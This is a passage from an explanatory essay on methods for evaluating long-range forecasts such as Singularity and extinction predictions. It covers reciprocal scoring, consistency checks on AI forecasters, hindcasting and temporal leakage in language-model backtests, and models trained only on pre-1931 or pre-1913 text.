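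Eight people is a small sample, and the study measured how much they expected to learn, not how much they learned. Nobody will know whether they change their minds as they said they would until the questions start to resolve in 2030. Metaculus has posted the extinction question and four of the most informative nearer-term questions, so many more people can now answer them.

Forecasters may also disagree about what an event would mean. The experts thought that extinction would be more than twice as likely if AI first took away people's freedoms on a large scale. A reader of the institute's summary objected that such an event might frighten governments into acting and so make extinction less likely. The researchers replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. In another of their studies, a similar group expected warning events that killed many people to reduce the danger.

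The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a related proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock that planners write clusters of questions whose answers would give early signs of which scenario is coming true.

### Predicting other people's predictions

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a way to score forecasts that nobody can check soon, or ever. They divide skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate and pay each person for predicting the other group's median answer. If you expect the other group to research the question carefully, your best strategy is to do the same.

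They tested this on ten questions, about the weather, oil prices, COVID-19 and other topics, whose answers would be known within a month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win a prize for being close to the real outcomes, and another for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The third could win a prize only by lottery. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both were more accurate than the third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the group predicting the panel's forecasts did slightly worse than the group predicting the outcomes.

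Reciprocal scoring therefore gets people to make an effort. But it worked in this case partly because the superforecasters were good at such questions and were competing for a prize based on the real outcomes. Two groups asked about a Singularity in 2045 may make the same mistake. Someone who expected AI to win gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025, but knew how superforecasters thought, would have scored best by copying their answer of about 2%.

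Forecasters could also agree without doing any work. Suppose three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and win only if their answers match. They could all research for weeks and answer 500 million, or they could all write 0. To discourage this, Karger and colleagues recommend choosing people with strong records, keeping the teams anonymous and making everyone explain their reasoning. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock want to use the method for extinction risks, but accept that it may improve forecasts only modestly, and perhaps only one to five years ahead.

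### Do the forecasts fit together?

We can find some mistakes without knowing any outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of a Singularity by 2045 and an 80% chance of none by then. She should be willing to pay 30p for a ticket that pays £1 if it comes by 2045, and 80p for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends £1.10 on tickets that will pay exactly £1 between them, so she is certain to lose 10p.

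A forecaster's probabilities can also be checked against each other. Her probability of a Singularity by 2040 can't be higher than her probability of one by 2045. If she gives AGI by 2045 a 40% chance, and a Singularity by then a 50% chance if there is AGI, she has to give a Singularity by 2045 at least a 20% chance.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) applied such checks to AI forecasting systems and compared the results with their Brier scores. Results on some checks correlated strongly with accuracy, so these checks can help identify poor forecasters before any questions resolve. But more capable systems may be both more consistent and more accurate, so making a forecaster more consistent wouldn't necessarily improve its accuracy.

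A forecaster can be consistent and still completely wrong. Someone certain that a Singularity will happen in 2031 and someone certain that one never will could both pass every consistency check.

### Forecasting the past

A hindcast tests a forecasting method on a period whose outcomes are already known, so nobody has to wait for the result. But those known outcomes can easily influence the test, a problem researchers call leakage. Passing a hindcast also doesn't guarantee that a method will keep working. Von Foerster's formula did fairly well when he tried it on earlier centuries, but it later failed.

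People make poor subjects for hindcasts because of hindsight bias. Fischhoff found that knowing an outcome influenced people's answers even when he asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. An engineer who tries to forecast the internet using only what people knew in 1980 has the same difficulty, and she also knows which of that year's thousands of projects to read about.

The outcome can also influence the choice of method. Suppose 20 useless formulas each have a 5% chance of passing a hindcast by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 64%, and the inventor is likely to publish a formula that passes.

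Language models looked like better test subjects than people, because a model's training text ends at some date, called the training cutoff. A model with a 2023 cutoff should have no information about 2024, whereas every living adult has some. Testing a model on events before its cutoff is much harder. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore what happened after a certain date doesn't work, because models can't reliably tell which of their information is too recent.

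Paleka and colleagues found that information about the outcome can get into these tests in several ways:

- **The question gives it away.** Suppose a visitor from 2035 asks you whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because otherwise the visitor couldn't know it yet. At least 3.8% of the questions in one set that researchers had used, and 10% in another, had this kind of flaw.
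- **The question is too specific.** One set, which researchers had generated from news reports, asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit. Nobody would have thought of asking this beforehand.
- **The search engine is modern.** When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic.
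- **The cutoff is wrong.** One version of GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023, but when they told it that the cutoff was in November, it gave the date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that month. They couldn't be sure that this was leakage, because newspapers had discussed a possible meeting in October.

The usual way to look for leakage is to compare a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier ones, researchers suspect that it has memorized the answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) showed that this check is unreliable. It tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so the models couldn't have memorized any answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, because their information was less out of date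 when those questions resolved.

Zhang and Stadie also proved that no one can tell from scores alone how much of a model's success comes from leakage, however many questions it answers. They suggest looking for a sudden jump in errors at the cutoff, because legitimate knowledge should become outdated gradually, while memorized answers end abruptly. Another option is to compare the model with one that can't have seen the answers. When they used such methods on five models that had looked suspicious, they found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested.

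Even a little leakage can make a model look much better at forecasting. Suppose that, without leaked information, a model would have given 40% to an event that happened, for a Brier score of 0.36 (lower is better). If leakage moves its forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.09. Zhang and Stadie expect the benefit to be greatest for events that surprised people at the time and that the training text covered well. Those are also the events we'd most like to use to test a Singularity forecaster, such as the rapid progress of AI since 2022, which surprised many people and has been written about extensively.

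### Models that have read only old books

Some researchers avoid the problem by training models only on text from before a certain date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes such models for Polish and lists several others. ChronoGPT has a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024, so researchers could run the same hindcast 26 times.

When it was released, talkie was the largest model with a much earlier cutoff. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1931. They then measured the probability it assigned to the words in short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. This probability fell for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then the decline levelled off.

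This isn't yet a measure of how well talkie can forecast. A description of a moon landing might get a low probability from talkie because nobody in 1930 used words like "astronaut" that way, even if the model rated a moon landing as fairly likely. The wording of a test affects these models' scores. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) rewrote some questions about everyday activities in the prose of the 1800s. The score of their model, TypewriterLM, rose from 36% to 40%, while a modern model's fell from 48% to 41%.

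Collections of old texts can also leak later information. Talkie has some information about the Second World War and the division of Germany, perhaps because modern editors had added introductions or footnotes to old books. Luo and colleagues traced two of their leaks to journals that a library had dated by their first issue, which is how a model with a cutoff of 1913 contained information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

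To measure leakage, they asked several models to explain historical events from before and after their cutoffs:

| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events explained correctly | Later events explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |

TimeCapsuleLLM showed the least leakage, but it could also explain very little of what its training should have covered. As these models get better at recalling their training text, they will probably reveal more leaks.

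In June 2026 Luo and colleagues still listed forecasting past events as a future use of such models. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. By MacIntyre's argument, a model that succeeded would have made the discovery rather than predicted it, but we would still learn something about whether machines can have radically new ideas.

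The most relevant hindcast for a Singularity would use a model trained only on texts from before the Industrial Revolution to forecast what came next. TypewriterLM's texts begin in 1700, but most come from the nineteenth century, when industry was already growing. Far fewer English books survive from before 1750, and a model trained only on those would probably be too weak to forecast anything.

### Does skill on ordinary questions carry over?

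These tests would be more useful if we knew that people who forecast ordinary events well also forecast extraordinary ones well. The best direct evidence comes from the tournament that included the question about Bostrom. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored the 38 that have resolved and found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on them and the probabilities they gave for the long-term catastrophes.

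We can't settle the argument by asking the people with the best records, because they disagree as much as the others do. This doesn't show that skill fails to carry over, since nobody knows yet who is right about 2100. The study might also have missed a weak correlation, because it had only 38 questions and experts and superforecasters differed little in accuracy.

The tournament also shows that success on ordinary questions can be a poor test of whether someone can forecast an extraordinary event. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. But neither rule can predict a break with the past, so we can't use a test that they pass to find people who can.

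Large collections of questions have similar limits. Paleka and colleagues examined ForecastBench, which researchers use to compare AI systems with people, and found that about half of its 6,402 questions came from a database of armed conflicts. Many of them were about whether violence in some region would increase. A system could become excellent at answering these without getting better at forecasting how machines improve.

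Scoring people only on questions where the trend broke, such as the mathematics olympiad, would reward those who always expect a break. Suppose trends break in one case out of ten, and lower scores are better. Someone who always gives a break a 50% chance will score 0.25 on the cases where one happened, while someone who always gives it 10% will score 0.81. Over all the cases, the first forecaster still scores 0.25, but the second scores 0.09. To find out who can predict breaks, researchers have to choose the questions before anyone knows which trends will break, and then wait.
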